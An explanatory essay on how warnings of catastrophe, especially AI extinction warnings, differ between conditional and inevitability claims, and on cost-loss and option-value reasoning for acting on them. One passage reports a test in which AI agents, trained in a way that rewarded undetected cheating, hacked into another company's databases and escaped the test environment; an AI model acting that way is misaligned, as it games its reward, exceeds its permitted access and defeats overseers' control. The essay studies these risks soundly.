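# From Warning to Action: Catastrophic Risk and Claims of Inevitability

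## What warnings of catastrophe say

A warning of catastrophe is a public statement that some very large harm may or will happen. The warning concerns a catastrophic risk, which is a chance of harm on the scale of a society or of humanity, usually hard or impossible to reverse. Flood engineers, epidemiologists, climate scientists and astronomers who track asteroids issue such warnings, and in recent years artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have issued some of the starkest. People mostly argue about whether a warning is true and pay less attention to what it asserts. Yet two speakers who sound equally grim may be giving opposite advice, because one wants people to act at once and the other believes there is nothing left to do.

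### Four claims

Take a dam above a town. An engineer who has inspected it could tell the town council any of these things:

- The dam has a one-in-ten chance of failing this winter.
- The dam will fail this winter unless the operator lowers the reservoir.
- The dam will fail this winter whatever anyone does.
- The heavy rain that strains the dam will come this winter whatever anyone does.

The one-in-ten figure is only a probability. The council can use it to judge how likely the dam is to fail and to rank the dam among the town's other worries, but not to decide what to do. The council still has to find out whether any repair would help and what it would cost.

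The sentence with "unless" is a conditional warning, a claim that a catastrophe will or may happen unless somebody takes a stated action. The engineer is asking the council to lower the reservoir or explain why not. People usually read more into "unless" than it strictly means. She has said that the dam will fail if the water stays high, but not that it will hold if the water is lowered. She presumably thinks lowering the water would help, but she would have to say separately how much.

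A forecast becomes a claim of inevitability when it adds that the event will happen "whatever anyone does." Someone who believes that the catastrophe itself is inevitable has no reason to try to prevent it. The townspeople can still leave, but a catastrophe that covered the whole planet would leave people nowhere to go. Someone who believes that such a catastrophe is inevitable is a fatalist, because they believe that what they do makes no difference to the outcome.

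The sentence about the rain also claims that something is inevitable, but that something is the cause. Nobody can stop the rain, but the council can still drain the reservoir. With technologies, the claim is usually that "someone will build it anyway". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, put it this way in 2019: "Technology happens because it is possible." The Guardian's *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025) quotes him and replies that technology happens because people make it happen. People who agree with Altman tend to ask their audience to prepare or adapt. The essay *AI is not inevitable* presents the choice as either stopping the construction of ever more powerful AI or merely trying to steer it while hoping for the best.

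A little probability shows how far these claims can come apart. Write C for the catastrophe and X for the action. The overall probability of the catastrophe is then

P(C) = P(C given X) × P(X) + P(C given no X) × P(no X).

The avertability of the catastrophe is how much the action lowers its probability, or P(C given no X) minus P(C given X). Suppose the engineer thinks the dam is 95% likely to fail with the reservoir high and 5% likely to fail with it low, and that the council is as likely to act as not. Her overall estimate is then 50%. A colleague also estimates 50%, but he thinks the crack has gone so far that the water level no longer matters. Lowering the water removes 90 percentage points of risk on her view and none on his, so a council that hears only "50%" cannot tell whether lowering it would help.

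Real warnings often mix the claims, and they can do so without harm. On August 28, 2005, the day before Hurricane Katrina reached Louisiana, the New Orleans office of the National Weather Service issued a bulletin forecasting that most of the area would be uninhabitable for weeks and that people out in the winds would face "certain death if struck" by flying debris. Nobody could divert the storm, and by then little could save the weaker buildings. But whether people died depended on where they were, so the certainty about the storm was the reason to leave.

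### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

The AI warning that people most often hear as a prophecy is the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads as president. "It" is artificial superintelligence, which MIRI's *The Problem* defines as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities.

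The title is a shortened form of a sentence that Kraus (2025) quotes in full in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal site Lawfare. According to that sentence, if any company or group, anywhere on the planet, builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like the present understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die.

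Each part of that sentence affects what a hearer should do. "Anyone" and "anywhere" mean that restraint by one company or country would not remove the danger, so the remedy has to be worldwide. "Builds it" refers to a future system; as Kraus notes, the authors are not worried about any AI that exists today. The phrases about current techniques and present understanding, which the title leaves out, limit the claim. It does not cover a superintelligence built much later, by other methods and with far better knowledge. MIRI expects that such methods exist in principle, but it calls them a long-term hope and sees no realistic prospect of them soon.

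The book's title includes "everyone dies" with no "probably". In the online supplement, under the heading *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, the authors say they did not mean the title to convey complete certainty. They compare it to shouting "Don't drink that! You'll die!" at a friend who is lifting a vial of poison. A brilliant doctor might save the friend, but nobody would mention that in the shout. People shout such things because the friend can still put the vial down. In the same passage, they write that our loved ones will very probably die "if the international community doesn't intervene".

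Kraus describes their proposed remedy as an international treaty that would monitor most of the world's high-performance AI chips and shut down all research that could lead to superintelligence. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review in a libertarian magazine, adds that they want a ban on holding more than eight of the most advanced chips without oversight, criminal penalties for AI research, and an international coalition ready to destroy rogue data centers by sabotage or air strike. MIRI (2024), in its communications strategy, had already aimed to convince the major powers to halt frontier AI development worldwide "before it is too late", and called this the most viable path. Its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% without "an aggressive near-term policy response". This probability is P(C given no X) in the notation above.

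By the book's own account, the warning is conditional, and the action it calls for is specific and enormous. The sympathetic *Book Review* on the forum LessWrong adds "(probably)" to the title and calls the book a message of hope. Kraus thinks the warning's central thesis is unproven, because nobody yet knows how hard it is to give an AI the goals its makers intend, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overpowering humanity, or what will happen in the years before a superintelligence exists. These objections concern whether the probability is as high as 90%, not whether the claim is conditional.

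Reason's reviewer, by contrast, takes the authors to believe that research will "inevitably" produce superintelligent machines, which will "inevitably" kill everyone, and he ends by accusing them of "stasis and despair". That accusation seems inconsistent with his own summary of their plans for preventing the machines, since people who had despaired would be unlikely to propose a rule about chips.

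Still, he has some excuse. According to Kraus, the book also says that superintelligence "will predictably be developed at some point". Combined with the title's claim that if anyone builds it, everyone dies, this seems to imply that everyone will die. That conclusion is an inevitability claim, and it follows only if "will predictably" means "whatever anyone does". The reasons for the forecast do not support so strong a reading. As Kraus reports them, they are that AI companies plan to build superintelligence and stand to profit from it, that AI may soon speed up AI research, and that no law of physics stands in the way. A treaty could change what companies are free to do. Although "predictably" was a careless word, the sentence is more naturally read as a forecast of where the present course leads, and "at some point" also leaves room for a superintelligence that comes late and is built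 by safer methods.

### A number with no action attached

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in physics for work that led to modern AI, gave another much-repeated warning. Fortune quotes him as seeing a "10% to 20% chance that these things will take over", which he called a "wild guess". The Irish Examiner's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* gives the same range for human extinction within three decades. Losing control and dying out are different events, so the meaning of the warning changes between the two reports.

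In neither version does the number come with an action. The remaining 80% to 90% could reflect a belief that the danger is modest, or a belief that the danger is grave and that people will probably deal with it. A hearer who wants to know what to do has to fill in the rest, and politicians do. Common Dreams reported in November 2026 that Senator Bernie Sanders cited Hinton and asked, "shouldn't we do everything in our power to prevent it?" Sanders went on to demand a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Hinton's estimate does not establish that either measure would work. Sanders supplied that premise himself. (Hinton makes conditional warnings too: the same article has him saying that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act.)

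A warning that gives a modest probability can also be conditional. On TVW, a public-affairs channel in Washington State, Aaron Scher of MIRI described the median view among AI researchers in one survey as about a 10% chance that the technology kills everyone "if we keep building it". This has the same form as MIRI's own warning, but the much smaller number changes the argument. The philosopher William MacAskill points out in an online exchange, *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the book does not argue for a "10% chance of ruin". Someone who wants to halt AI because of a 10% risk has to explain why that is too much to accept, which few people would ask about a 90% risk. People in the field dispute these figures, which they call p(doom), meaning a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster.

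### How the claims run together

Headlines have little room for conditions. *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025), a Semafor article on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, keeps a condition in its headline but makes it milder. Yudkowsky and Soares object to building superintelligence with present methods at any speed. Reason's headline denies an unconditional forecast that the machines are coming to kill you, which is easier to dismiss than the conditional warning. The Irish Examiner's phrase about shortening odds comes from betting, where the people quoting odds on a horse do not control how it runs.

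The authors chose flat wording deliberately. Soares argues in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* that audiences notice when a speaker substitutes a safer topic, and that society will not stop a "suicide race" it has never heard of. He may well be right about the politics, but blunt sentences spread easily because they are short, and they often leave out what to do about the danger.

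Speakers themselves also move from one claim to another. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky once told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI. That overall probability leaves 0.5% for every other outcome, including a treaty that works, so someone can state it and still hold the conditional warning only if they think the treaty has almost no chance. In a 2022 post, ostensibly an April Fools' joke, Yudkowsky had gone further and called survival "unattainable". Critics who read the 2025 book as prophecy had therefore already heard such predictions from him.

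Other apparent shifts disappear when one looks at what the speaker said was lost. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) finds AI critics moving toward "a sort of fatalism" and quotes Soares as saying, "We've run out of time." The article explains that time has run out for technological safeguards, and that raising the alarm is all that remains. Losing one remedy doesn't mean losing all of them, and raising the alarm is useful only if someone can still respond.

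Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, combined two of the claims in the November 2026 post that prompted Sanders's remarks. He wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that how humanity acts over the next year will matter greatly, but he also urged the industry to stop assuming that superintelligence is inevitable. The opening sounds like an inevitability claim about the cause. The rest is a conditional warning, but the only remedy it offers is "meaningfully different actions" from the default path, which gives readers almost nothing to act on. Will Fithian, a statistics professor at Berkeley, complained that Wang gave no hint of what those actions were and did not say that Meta would slow down.

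The word "doomer", an informal and mostly unfriendly name for a person who expects, or merely talks about, an AI catastrophe, makes this worse. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* applies it to both Yudkowsky and Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, who had lectured leaders on how AI could wipe out humanity. It treats Altman as a milder case because his apocalyptic talk at least advertises real products. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses "doomerism" for the belief that doom is inevitable and also for a quasi-religious way of thinking about risk. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi rejects this usage as a slur. The label therefore covers people who put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, people who want a treaty and people who have given up. A listener can learn from it roughly how gloomy a speaker sounds, but not whether the speaker thinks the catastrophe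 can be averted.

### From hearing a warning to acting on it

Even if the engineer's warning is clear, conditional and correct, the townspeople may do nothing, often because of what they know about each other.

Common knowledge is something that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on without end. If each council member has privately read the engineer's letter, they all know about the crack, but it becomes common knowledge only when someone reads the letter aloud at a meeting.

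In pluralistic ignorance, each member of a group hides their concern and takes the others' calm as evidence of safety. For example, every member of a council may worry about a dam but still vote to discuss other matters because nobody else has brought it up.

A warning can fail at any of several steps before people respond to it. People have to notice it. They have to believe it, which depends on the evidence and on how far they trust the speaker. They have to judge it worth acting on, which depends as much on whether the catastrophe can be averted as on how probable it is. Someone who has heard "unless" as "whatever anyone does" will see no reason to act, however firmly they believe the forecast. Where no one can avert the catastrophe alone, people also have to expect that enough others will act, and pluralistic ignorance can hold back a whole town even when each person has privately decided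 that the danger is real. Finally, somebody has to act, which in the town requires a person with the authority to open the sluice gates and the money to pay for the water that runs out.

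## When a risk is large enough to act on

The town council has to decide whether the risk of the dam failing justifies the expense of lowering the reservoir. It can do this without knowing whether the dam will fail. Weather forecasters have a simple rule for such decisions, which dates from the early twentieth century.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a storm would cause a loss L, and a precaution costing C would prevent all of it. Anyone who takes the precaution pays C whether or not the storm comes. Anyone who goes without it pays L if the storm comes and nothing otherwise. If the storm has probability p, going without costs p × L on average, so the precaution is the cheaper course when

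p × L > C, which is the same as p > C/L.

Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* derives this rule for people who use the forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They should act when the probability of the event exceeds the cost-loss ratio, C/L, which is the cost of acting divided by the loss it would prevent. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) mentions a governor who must decide whether to evacuate a coastal city before a possible hurricane. If the evacuation costs a tenth of what the city would otherwise lose, the governor should order it once the probability passes 10%. The loss can include human suffering if someone puts a number on it.

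A governor who evacuates at a little over 10% will do so for nothing almost nine times out of ten. That does not make the rule wrong, although the public's patience with false alarms then becomes one of the costs. In some trades people should act on much lower probabilities. The studies that Richardson collects put the cost-loss ratio at 0.03 for drying raisins, between 0.02 and 0.05 for orchards, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. A fruit grower and a road engineer can look at the same 8% forecast of frost and rightly do opposite things. (Bodies that track asteroids fix thresholds of this kind in advance.)

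The rule minimises the average expense over many decisions, but extinction can happen only once. Richardson shows that the rule keeps its form if one replaces money with utility, a measure of how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another. People who especially dread the large loss will then act at a lower probability than C/L, and he thinks most people are probably like this.

### What the action changes

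The simple rule assumes that the precaution works perfectly. Few precautions do, and against a catastrophe one can seldom hope for more than better odds. Write p0 for the probability of the catastrophe without the action and p1 for the probability with it. Doing nothing costs p0 × L on average. Acting costs C, plus p1 × L for the risk that remains. Acting is therefore better when

(p0 − p1) × L > C.

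The difference p0 − p1 is the avertability. The engineer and her colleague disagreed about it, although both gave an overall figure of 50%. Richardson gets an equivalent result by assuming the action prevents only part of the loss and dividing the cost by that part.

Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of 1,000, and a measure to reduce its risk costs 20 in the same units. If the measure cuts the risk from 10% to 6%, it averts an expected loss of 40, twice its cost. If it cuts the risk from 90% to 89%, it averts an expected loss of only 10, so it isn't worth buying. The case for acting is weaker in the second example, even though the disaster is nine times as likely. At this cost, a measure is worth buying only if it lowers the risk by more than two percentage points, whatever the initial risk.

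A high probability matters in one respect, because it leaves more risk to remove. A measure can cut a 90% risk by 40 percentage points but not a 10% risk, so somebody facing the 90% risk should search hard for such a measure. But the high probability alone is no reason to think one exists. If a catastrophe is inevitable, p0 and p1 are both 1, and no spending on prevention passes the test.

The rule also does not require certainty that the disaster is coming. A council that refuses to pay until the engineer can prove that the dam will fail is treating every probability below 100% as zero.

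A measure can pass the test without being the best one available. Spending 70 to cut the 10% risk to 2% would pass, since it averts an expected loss of 80, but it would leave the council only 10 better off, compared with 20 for the cheaper measure.

### Waiting for better evidence

So far the choice has been between acting now and never acting, but people can usually also wait and learn more. The value of waiting depends on what they will still be able to undo later.

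The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked this out for the development of wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with a forest that its owner can clear for farming. Suppose that clearing it now brings 100 in all. Keeping it brings 10 in the meantime, and later it will be worth either 160 or nothing, with equal chances. An owner who had to make a permanent choice today would clear it, because keeping it is worth only 90 on average. But suppose the owner can wait to learn what the forest is worth and, if it is worth nothing, clear it then for 60. Waiting brings 10 plus an even chance of 160 or 60, which comes to 120 on average. The extra 20 over the best permanent choice today is the option value.

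*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) shows that option value is never negative and does not depend on a dislike of risk. A person who chooses after learning the facts can still make the choice they would have made without them, so on average they do at least as well. If there is nothing to learn, the option value is zero and waiting has no benefit.

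Option value favours whichever course leaves the other one open. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, contrasts "wait and learn" with "act, then learn". He argues that regulators who face an uncertain and irreversible loss should be willing to pay something to stay flexible. But precautions can be irreversible too. As OECD points out, climate policy involves both warming that nobody can reverse and money that nobody can recover once a government has spent it on cutting emissions. The rule then becomes

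(p0 − p1) × L + V > C,

where V is the value of the choices that the action keeps open, less the value of those it closes off. V is probably positive for lowering a reservoir by a few metres, because the operator can let it fill again. It could easily be negative for demolishing the dam. It may also be small. OECD reports a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth.

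When acting later costs more, a better forecast may not be worth waiting for. Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, extend the cost-loss rule to an organiser who may have to cancel a Saturday event because of the weather. Friday's forecast will be better than Thursday's, but cancelling will cost more. Suppose cancelling costs 50 on Thursday and 100 on Friday, and bad weather during the event would cost 1,000. Suppose also that there is a 40% chance that Friday's forecast will be bad enough to make the organiser cancel, and a 3% chance of bad weather if the event goes ahead. Waiting then costs 58 on average (40 from cancelling on Friday and 18 from bad weather during the event), so the organiser should cancel on Thursday. If the chance of a bad forecast on Friday is only 20%, waiting costs 44 on average and is the better choice.

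Jewson and colleagues see the same dilemma in coastal flood defences, where a local government that waits for better sea-level projections leaves the coast unprotected in the meantime. Delay can also make a measure less effective. For example, the measure that would cut a risk from 10% to 6% today might cut it only to 9% next year, because it would have less time to work. At a cost of 20, it would avert an expected loss of 40 if adopted now, but only 10 if adopted next year. A government that puts it off for a year to gather evidence has in practice turned it down. That may still be the right decision, but the government should be able to say what it expects to learn and how it could still act on it.

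People disagree about whether AI leaves time to wait. An essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute argues for anticipating harms when progress is fast, discoveries can reach the public quickly, outcomes could be very good or very bad, and people have some means of influencing them. It argues that AI largely meets these conditions, since a company can deliver a new model to billions of people in a software update. But it acknowledges that the speed of deployment is disputed, and cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who hold that research on a technology often takes a long time to turn into products. If they are right, governments have more time to learn before deciding what to do.

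### Whether p(doom) figures can guide policy

The rule needs estimates of p0 and p1, but Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) argues that nobody has usable ones for human extinction by AI. It considers how a forecaster could justify such an estimate to a sceptic. Insurers extrapolate from past accidents, but no past event resembles losing control of a superintelligence. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a giant asteroid impact because they have seen thousands of small ones and understand the physics. AI risk depends on technical progress and on governments, and nobody has a comparable model of either. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgment, and experts' judgments differ very widely.

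The evidence for that comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. For months, AI experts and "superforecasters", who specialise in forecasting, tried to persuade one another about the risk of human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert gave extinction by AI a 3% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times lower than 12%.

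Past performance cannot show who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. With a standard scoring method, it would take something like a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart. They also argue that a state that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a guess reasonable people can reject does not provide one.

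Much of this is persuasive. A government that banned the open release of AI models because some experts had a p(doom) of 10% would struggle to justify the ban to the companies that lost business. A commenter on the essay adds that p(doom) is the wrong quantity for policy anyway. If people were certain to deflect any asteroid that threatened the Earth, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but they would still need to deflect the asteroids. The commenter argues that with AI, a world without precautions is hard even to define, because companies make their systems controllable in order to sell them. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants a single baseline, but a less serious one for a legislature comparing the future with and without a particular law, though it still has to estimate the difference.

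The problem is Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, because they think restrictions would probably increase the risk, and should choose policies that help "even if the risk is negligible". Aryeh Englander replied on AI Snake Oil, their newsletter, that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it either. He added that policies should also work if the risk is high. Requiring a precaution to help even when the risk is negligible would rule out most insurance, as well as smoke alarms, which are a waste of money in a house that cannot burn. Yet governments spend heavily on preventing terrorist attacks whose probability they can only guess at.

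The decision also requires an estimate, even if it is never written down. A government that declines to pay C is acting as if the measure would avert less than C. The wide range of estimates is a good reason to distrust any one of them, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a survey average does not fix this, but the range does not justify using an estimate of zero.

"p(Doom) Is Stupid" (2026), an essay in the Breakthrough Journal, urges people to examine the specific ways AI could do harm. Its writers, who have long argued with environmentalists about the dangers of technology, discuss a test in which OpenAI's agents hacked into databases at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They say that training had rewarded undetected cheating, the test environment was badly secured, and OpenAI had deliberately switched off its standard safeguards. A company can fix each of these problems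 without agreeing on a p(doom). The essay also rejects extinction as the standard for AI safety, because a nuclear war that AI helped to start could kill hundreds of millions of people and still leave survivors.

Estimating p0 − p1 one pathway at a time is sensible, and it suits the cost-loss rule better than a single overall estimate does. But it will miss dangers that nobody has thought of, and people who expect new risks to look like old ones may stop searching too soon. The writers also emphasize that the alarming incidents happened in tests, but this is of limited reassurance in the Hugging Face case, because the agents got out of the test.

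### Tiny chances of vast losses

The rule seems to go wrong when L is enormous. If extinction means the loss of everyone who might ever live, L has no obvious upper limit, and the slightest reduction in the probability of extinction outweighs any cost. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because an infinite reward outweighs any amount of doubt. Followed consistently, such reasoning would put preventing extinction ahead of every other public purpose. It would also not make clear what to do, because for almost any policy, someone can imagine a tiny chance that it would cause extinction instead of preventing it.

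One way to avoid this problem is to count only the roughly eight billion people now alive. A measure that cut the chance of extinction by one in a trillion would then save less than a hundredth of a life on average, which would justify little spending. A measure that cut it by a tenth of a percentage point would save eight million lives on average. People who think future generations matter equally will find this limit arbitrary, but it shows that the AI warnings don't depend on the wager. The people who issue them put the risk far above one in a trillion, and even the superforecasters' 0.38% is about one in 260.

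Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the problem returns even without infinities, because with billions of lives at stake, a 1% risk seems to justify measures as drastic as stopping AI development. It could, if the measure reduced the risk enough to outweigh its drawbacks. But acting on a 1% risk is not paradoxical. Orchard owners act to protect fruit at odds not much higher. Sunstein, in a passage quoted by City Journal, holds that a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths deserves at least as much attention as a 50% chance of 200 deaths (each averages 100 deaths).

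The remaining part of the objection is about evidence. When p0 and p1 are very close, a small error in either can be larger than the difference between them, so it is reasonable to ask for a mechanism that others can check before committing large resources. The cost-loss rule also does not determine how small a probability must be before one may ignore it altogether, which is an unsolved question.

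### Precautions that do harm

Precautions can create dangers as well as expense, which is why Sunstein (2005) argues in *Laws of Fear* that the precautionary principle is incoherent. The principle has many versions. A strong one is the Wingspread Declaration, which environmentalists issued in 1998. It calls for precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science has not yet established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

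Sunstein (2002) explains in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that regulating and doing nothing can both threaten health or the environment. Keeping a new drug off the market spares some patients its side effects but leaves others without a treatment. A principle that forbids every risky step therefore forbids every option, including doing nothing. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice only some of the risks. For instance, they feel losses more keenly than forgone gains, and they tend to assume that nature is benign. The philosopher Hans Jonas's rule of heeding the worse forecast has a similar problem when every course of action has a terrible forecast.

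Under the cost-loss rule, any expected harm from a precaution is added to its cost. Suppose the measure that cuts a risk from 10% to 6% also brings a 3% chance of another disaster that is just as bad. The measure averts an expected loss of 40, but it now costs 20 and adds an expected loss of 30, so it is no longer worth taking. Anyone who proposes to halt AI research has to count the medical and scientific benefits that the halt would delay, along with any danger it would create.

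Weighing the risks on both sides can also favour precaution. Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* objects that critics treat those risks as if they were always equal. It argues that drilling offshore oil wells could cause an irreversible catastrophe, while saving energy to avoid drilling carries no comparable risk. Sunstein objects only to the strong precautionary principle. He does not object to the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) goes further and supports special precautions against worst cases, partly because politicians may delay without good reason when the costs are immediate and the benefits come much later.

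### Measures for people who disagree about the odds

People who disagree about a probability may still agree on what to do. If a measure removes a fixed share r of the risk, then p0 − p1 is r × p0, and the measure is worth taking whenever p0 is greater than C/(r × L). One can calculate this break-even probability first and then ask who thinks the risk is higher. The table does this for three measures against an AI catastrophe with a loss of 1,000. The costs and shares are invented for illustration, and the costs include any harm the measures do.

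| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Worth taking if the risk exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reporting of serious AI incidents | 0.3 | 10% | 0.3% |
| Better security around tests of powerful models | 5 | 25% | 2% |
| A worldwide halt | 200 | 80% | 25% |

On these figures, the median superforecaster, who puts the risk at 0.38%, would support only the reporting. The median AI expert, at 3%, would also support the security. Hinton, at 10% to 20%, would support the same two measures. Anyone who puts the risk above 25% would support all three, including MIRI's research leaders, at 90%. Much of the disagreement over p(doom) therefore doesn't affect whether people would support the cheaper measures.

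The table overstates agreement by using the same r for everyone. People with very different estimates of the danger usually disagree about the remedies too. Someone may put the risk at 90% because they believe that nothing short of a halt would help much, and may expect better security to lower it only to 89.8%. Better security would then avert 2 at a cost of 5, so this person would oppose a measure that people with far lower estimates support.

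The most defensible measures do some good on almost any view of AI. Securing the systems on which companies test their models also protects outsiders from human criminals, who can cause damage without superintelligence. Incident reports help people revise their estimates. A register of advanced AI chips would do little to reduce the danger by itself, but it could help governments carry out a halt faster if they later decided on one. Under the rule, the register's V is high, and a government could abandon it with modest losses.

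A halt itself has large enough downsides that whether to impose one does depend on p0, on how much of the risk it would remove, and on how soon governments could lift it if the danger turned out to be small.

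## Why a likely catastrophe is not an unavoidable one

Under the cost-loss rule, spending on prevention is not worthwhile if no action can lower the risk of a catastrophe. But people who believe a catastrophe is unavoidable have often only heard a gloomy forecast. Inferring "nothing will stop it" from "it will happen" is a mistake that ancient philosophers called the "idle argument".

### The Lazy Argument

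Cicero, in *De Fato* (1942 translation), records an argument that philosophers called idle, or lazy, because anyone who obeyed it would do nothing at all. It concerns a person who has fallen ill:

1. If fate has settled that you will recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If fate has settled that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. Fate has settled one or the other.
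4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

The argument that action is pointless does not depend on a belief in fate. As Cicero notes, one can also make it from the claim that "you will recover" has been either true or false from all eternity.

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed in fate but still rejected the argument. He said that some events are fated together with others. If Laius is fated to have a son, he is also fated to sleep with a woman, so it is false that he will have the son whether or not he sleeps with one. If Milo is going to wrestle at Olympia, he is going to have an opponent. It may likewise be fated that a patient will recover by calling a doctor, in which case it is false that she will recover whether or not she calls one. This shows only that a fated recovery may depend on a doctor. Whether it does is a medical question.

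Londoners had their own version of the fatalist argument during the Second World War. *Bringing About the Past* (Dummett, 1964) describes a man who sets off for the air-raid shelter when the siren sounds, and a fatalist who tries to stop him. The fatalist argues that either a bomb will kill the man that night or it won't. If it will, his precautions will fail. If it won't, he will survive without them, so they are superfluous. People applied this reasoning even to single bombs, saying that each one either had your number on it or did not.

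Dummett finds the fatalist's mistake in the step from "you will survive even if you take no precautions" to "your precautions are superfluous". In a weak sense of "if" used in formal logic, "If you stay out of the shelter, you will survive" is true whenever the man survives, for whatever reason, so the fatalist can claim it in that sense. But a weak "if" sentence is also true whenever its first half is false. So if the man goes to the shelter, "If you stay out of the shelter, a bomb will kill you" is true as well. Both sentences can be true of a man whose life the shelter saved, so the fatalist's sentence cannot show that he would have been safe in the street.

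One can also read "if" more strongly, as a claim about what would have happened had he stayed out of the shelter. If he would have survived anyway, the precautions really were superfluous. But his survival doesn't prove this, since the shelter may be why he is alive. Dummett prefers to argue using the weak sense because the stronger one is notoriously hard to define.

Some philosophers try to block the argument at an earlier step, by denying that statements about the future are true or false yet. Dummett thinks this achieves little, because the fatalist can start again from the claim that "a bomb will kill you" will become either true or false.

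### Certain, determined and unavoidable

An outcome is certain, or nearly so, when a forecaster has good reason to give it a probability close to 100%. It is determined when earlier causes, including the causes of people's choices, leave only one way for events to go. It is unavoidable when nothing people can do would prevent it. People who call a disaster inevitable tend to treat these three claims as the same.

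Yet a disaster can be almost certain and easy to avoid. Suppose the engineer keeps her figures for the dam, 95% with the reservoir high and 5% with it low, but after several council meetings, she puts the chance that the council will act at 2%. Her overall estimate rises from 50% to about 93%, only because she now thinks the council is less likely to act. Lowering the water would still reduce the risk by 90 percentage points.

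Chrysippus drew the same distinction between what will not happen and what cannot happen. He said that a jewel can be broken even if nobody ever breaks it. His opponent, the logician Diodorus, held that only what is or will be true is possible. On that view, no council that failed to open the sluice gates could have opened them, and few people in a flooded town would accept that excuse.

A disaster need not be unavoidable even if earlier causes determine it. Suppose that causes from before the dam operator's birth fix what she will do this winter. The dam still holds if she opens the gates and fails if she leaves them shut, so the outcome depends on what she does. Carneades, a sceptic whom Cicero also reports, objected that if earlier causes fix everything, nothing is in our power, yet some things plainly are. Philosophers still disagree about whether a person whose choice was determined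 could have chosen otherwise, and Chrysippus's reply doesn't settle that. But the difficulty applies to ordinary plans as much as to catastrophes, so it gives nobody a special reason to stop trying to save a dam.

A disaster can also be unavoidable even when it is uncertain. The engineer's colleague thinks lowering the water would not help, but still gives the dam an even chance of surviving.

Whether a catastrophe is avoidable depends on who is acting and when. A tenant living below a dam cannot open its gates, but the council can. Even the council may be unable to prevent a flood in November that it could have prevented by acting in June.

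### Planning around one's own failure

If the council will almost certainly do nothing, the tenant may reasonably plan on that basis. She can try to change the council's mind, but the decision is otherwise outside her control. It is less clear whether the council may treat its own inaction as a given.

Philosophers discuss this distinction through the case of Professor Procrastinate, best known from Jackson and Pargetter's *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986). In Baker's version, in *Knowing Yourself*, the professor is invited to review a friend's book. His review would bring out merits that other reviewers would miss. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and no review will appear, which is the worst result. If he declines, someone else will write a review that is less good than his would have been. Nothing stops him from accepting and writing the review, but he won't write it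 if he accepts.

Actualists say he should decline, because they judge each option by what he would actually go on to do. Possibilists say he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course he can follow.

Both answers have troubling consequences. Under possibilism, the professor must choose a course that he can foresee will end in failure, even if the failure would cost someone's life. Possibilism also fits poorly with ordinary prudence, since a person who overeats is wise to keep junk food out of the house even though he could leave it uneaten. Actualism excuses people from duties because they are going to neglect them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) gives the example of a murderer who will kill ten people later unless he kills one now. Actualists have to say that he should kill the one, although he could kill nobody.

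Jackson and Pargetter are actualists, but they give two verdicts. Between accepting and declining, the professor ought to decline. Among the longer courses of action open to him, he ought to accept and write the review. He can't do both, but if he did accept and write the review, accepting would no longer lead to nothing, so he would no longer have a duty to decline. The solution is ingenious, but it leaves the professor unsure which reply to send.

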